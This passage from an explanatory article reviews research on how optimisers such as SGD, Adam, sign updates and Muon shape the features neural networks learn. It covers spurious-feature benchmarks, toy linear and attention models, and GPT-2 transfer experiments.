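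The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, each with a fixed output weight of 1 or −1. Vasudeva and colleagues proved that gradient descent aligns every neuron with the first axis, which gives a straight boundary. Under sign updates, neurons with an output weight of −1 still end up along the first axis, but those with an output weight of 1 turn towards (1, 1) or (1, −1), and the boundary bends.

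Under gradient descent, a neuron's update is proportional to its output weight times the average of yx over the examples that activate it, where y is the label, 1 or −1. Suppose a neuron with an output weight of 1 points right with a slight upward tilt. It responds to nearly all the positive examples, and their second coordinates almost cancel because half lie above the axis and half below. The tilt makes it respond to slightly more of the upper cluster, which leaves a small upward component. If the update is proportional to (0.1, 0.001), gradient descent moves the neuron 100 times as far right as up, so it stays close to the first axis. A sign update would instead take a step of (1, 1), moving the neuron equally far right and up.

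For a neuron with an output weight of −1, an upward tilt produces a downward update. Sign updates push the neuron up and down alternately while moving it steadily left, so only the leftward movement accumulates.

The proof assumes unlimited data, a simplified linear loss and Adam without its running averages. The difference between the optimisers is also less complete when each cluster shrinks to a single point. Vasudeva and colleagues derive formulas for this case, in which about 15% of neurons use both inputs under gradient descent and 30% under sign updates. When they trained on 5,000 examples with cross-entropy and ordinary Adam, the boundary still bent, but accuracy on new data was only 0.32 percentage points higher than with gradient descent.

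### Results with spurious features

The choice of optimiser mattered more on some datasets with a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in training but is unreliable elsewhere. Vasudeva and colleagues grouped the test examples by label and spurious feature, and reported each classifier's accuracy on its worst group.

| Dataset | Feature to learn | Spurious feature | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
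| Dominoes | Car or truck | Handwritten digit above it | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Waterbirds | Land or water bird | Background | 72.0% | 73.4% |
| CelebA | Blonde hair or not | Gender | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| MultiNLI | How two sentences relate | Negation words | 54.4% | 67.2% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of a demographic group | 43.7% | 69.6% |

The differences on Waterbirds and CelebA are within the variation between runs. On CivilComments, SGD's average accuracy across groups was also about 11 points lower, so part of its deficit may come from poor training rather than a preference for the spurious feature. MultiNLI is stronger evidence because average accuracy differed by less than two points. The experiments on every dataset except Dominoes used pretrained networks, so they test how the optimiser changes existing features as well as how it builds new ones.

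In the Dominoes training data, the digit matched the label 95% of the time and the vehicle always did. Refitting only the readout on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy to 71.0% for SGD and 84.7% for Adam. Both networks had therefore encoded much more about the vehicle than their original readouts used. As with gradient starvation, most of the failure came from how the readout weighted the features, although Adam's hidden layers also held more useful information.

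In one artificial task, Adam's network learned the useful feature better than SGD's but encoded the spurious one less accessibly, which complicates the idea that Adam simply keeps more features. The label depended on a complicated function of eight bits, and a separate, spurious bit predicted it less reliably. Refitted readouts from Adam's network had a correlation of 0.87 with the complicated function, against 0.51 for SGD. For the spurious bit, the correlations were 0.36 for Adam and 0.78 for SGD.

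### Learning every component at the same speed

Muon removes the order in which gradient descent learns features. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, analysed a simplified version that equalises the directions exactly and doesn't average past gradients. In a two-layer linear network whose tiny starting weights line up with the modes of the task, a mode's incoming and outgoing weights each grow at a constant rate of 1. At time t, the network has therefore learned

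min(t², s)

of a mode with strength s. For modes of strength 2 and 1, both products reach 1 at time 1, when the weaker mode is complete. The stronger mode finishes at time 1.41. Gradient descent, by contrast, learns the stronger mode first.

A similar difference appears in attention heads. Dragutinović and colleagues studied a simplified attention layer without the usual softmax. In a simulation with two components to learn and 20 heads, gradient descent used only as many heads as the task required, while simplified Muon used all 20. The choice of optimiser can therefore determine whether the layer uses one head or many for a component, even when the architecture and task are the same.

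Spreading a computation across many parts can prevent a network from finding what several tasks have in common. Dragutinović and colleagues tested this with seven input domains and seven output domains, a toy version of a model that handles text, images and sound. Each input domain represented the numbers 1 to 4 with its own vectors, and the network had to produce the same four target vectors in every output domain. Each domain had its own linear encoder or decoder, but all signals passed through one shared 64 × 64 matrix.

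Training covered 14 of the 49 possible pairings of input and output domains, with each input domain appearing only with its matching output domain and the next one. SGD found a shared solution that also worked on the pairings absent from training. Its rank was about 4, the smallest that can handle four independent inputs. Simplified Muon fitted the 14 training pairings equally well, but its solution had a much higher rank and failed on most of the other pairings. It had learned the same mapping repeatedly for different pairings.

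The size of the gradient explains why SGD found the shared solution. A pathway that serves many pairings receives a gradient contribution from each one, so it grows faster than pathways that serve only a few. The shared pathway removes most of the error before the specialised ones can grow. Simplified Muon equalises the steps, so the shared pathway loses this advantage. Zhang and Bottou wanted training to accumulate features that a single run misses, but here the extra structure consisted of separate solutions to a problem that needed only one.

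### When richer features help

Whether learning features in parallel helps with a spurious feature depends on which feature is stronger. Dragutinović and colleagues used ordinary Muon to train small convolutional networks on handwritten digits with one extra bright pixel. The pixel's position matched the digit, so the networks could solve the training task using either the pixel or the handwriting. They were then tested on images without the pixel and on images where the pixel and the handwriting indicated different digits.

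When the pixel was faint, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on digits alone. SGD learned the digit's shape first and relied on it for longer, while Muon learned both features together. When the pixel was bright, SGD learned the pixel first, and Muon did better because it also learned the shape. The comparison used the best accuracy reached at any point in training, so getting that accuracy in practice would require knowing when to stop training.

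Linear probes decoded both features perfectly from the last hidden layer of either network. But when the features conflicted at the default pixel intensity, the SGD network relied more on the digit and the Muon network relied more on the pixel. The choice of optimiser changed the features' relative influence, though both remained in the representation.

This result helps reconcile the two studies. The spurious feature was usually the easier one in Vasudeva and colleagues' datasets, so an optimiser that gave harder features more weight improved performance. In the faint-pixel images, the useful feature was the stronger one, and SGD's bias towards it helped. Richer features are therefore useful when they add information that stays reliable, but a network's features can also become richer because it learns an unreliable cue or solves the same problem several times.

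### How far the results reach in language models

Dragutinović and colleagues also tested a two-layer transformer on sequences that count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of a fixed size. Training included steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The network trained with SGD could then count in steps of −2, but those trained with Muon and Adam could not. SGD lost this advantage when the researchers replaced squared error with cross-entropy, added layer normalisation, added MLP layers or made the attention heads smaller. Language models normally use the first three, so this task gives little reason to expect SGD to find more general solutions there.

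Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, used each optimiser to train GPT-2 models with 124 million and 354 million parameters. The Muon models were better at predicting text containing typing errors. They also had lower loss after further training on three instruction datasets, even though all the models were trained with Adam at that stage. At the smaller size, probes found larger margins in most layers of the Muon model than in the Adam model.

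Ruan and colleagues measured how widely each layer spreads its activity using effective rank,

exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ),

where qᵢ is the share of the total squared activity along direction i. Activity spread equally over ten directions has an effective rank of 10. In the smaller GPT-2 model, the average across layers was 16.0 with Muon and 11.1 with Adam. In an image transformer, the averages were 6.9 with Muon, 3.4 with SGD and only 1.9 with Adam. If sign-like updates always produced more varied representations, Adam should have scored higher than SGD.

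A network can have a higher effective rank without encoding more features, because it may spread the same information over more directions. One very strong direction can also keep effective rank low while many weaker directions still carry information, as with the massive activations in Pythia-160M. Muon's better results on new tasks are more direct evidence of useful features. However, Ruan and colleagues gave both optimisers the same training budget instead of stopping at the same loss, so Muon's models may have transferred better partly because they had learned to predict text better. The researchers proved that idealised Muon has a higher effective rank than Adam at equal loss in a simple linear classifier, but that result does not extend to GPT-2.

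Muon may also have a drawback, since Dragutinović and colleagues cite experiments in which GPT-2 memorised more when trained and fine-tuned with Muon than with Adam or SGD. Ruan and colleagues left SGD out of their language experiments because it does not train GPT-style models effectively in that setting. These experiments therefore can't show whether Muon or Adam learns richer features than SGD, which is the comparison most of the small-model theory relies on.

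The optimiser's effects can persist when training moves to new data. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) found a mismatch when researchers pretrained NanoChat, a small language model, with either Adam or Muon and fine-tuned it with the other. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank additions to them, reduced the mismatch in both directions. The proposed explanation is that Adam and Muon favour different norms and so leave differently structured weights. Theorems for simple models make this plausible, but networks with differently structured weights may still encode the same features.
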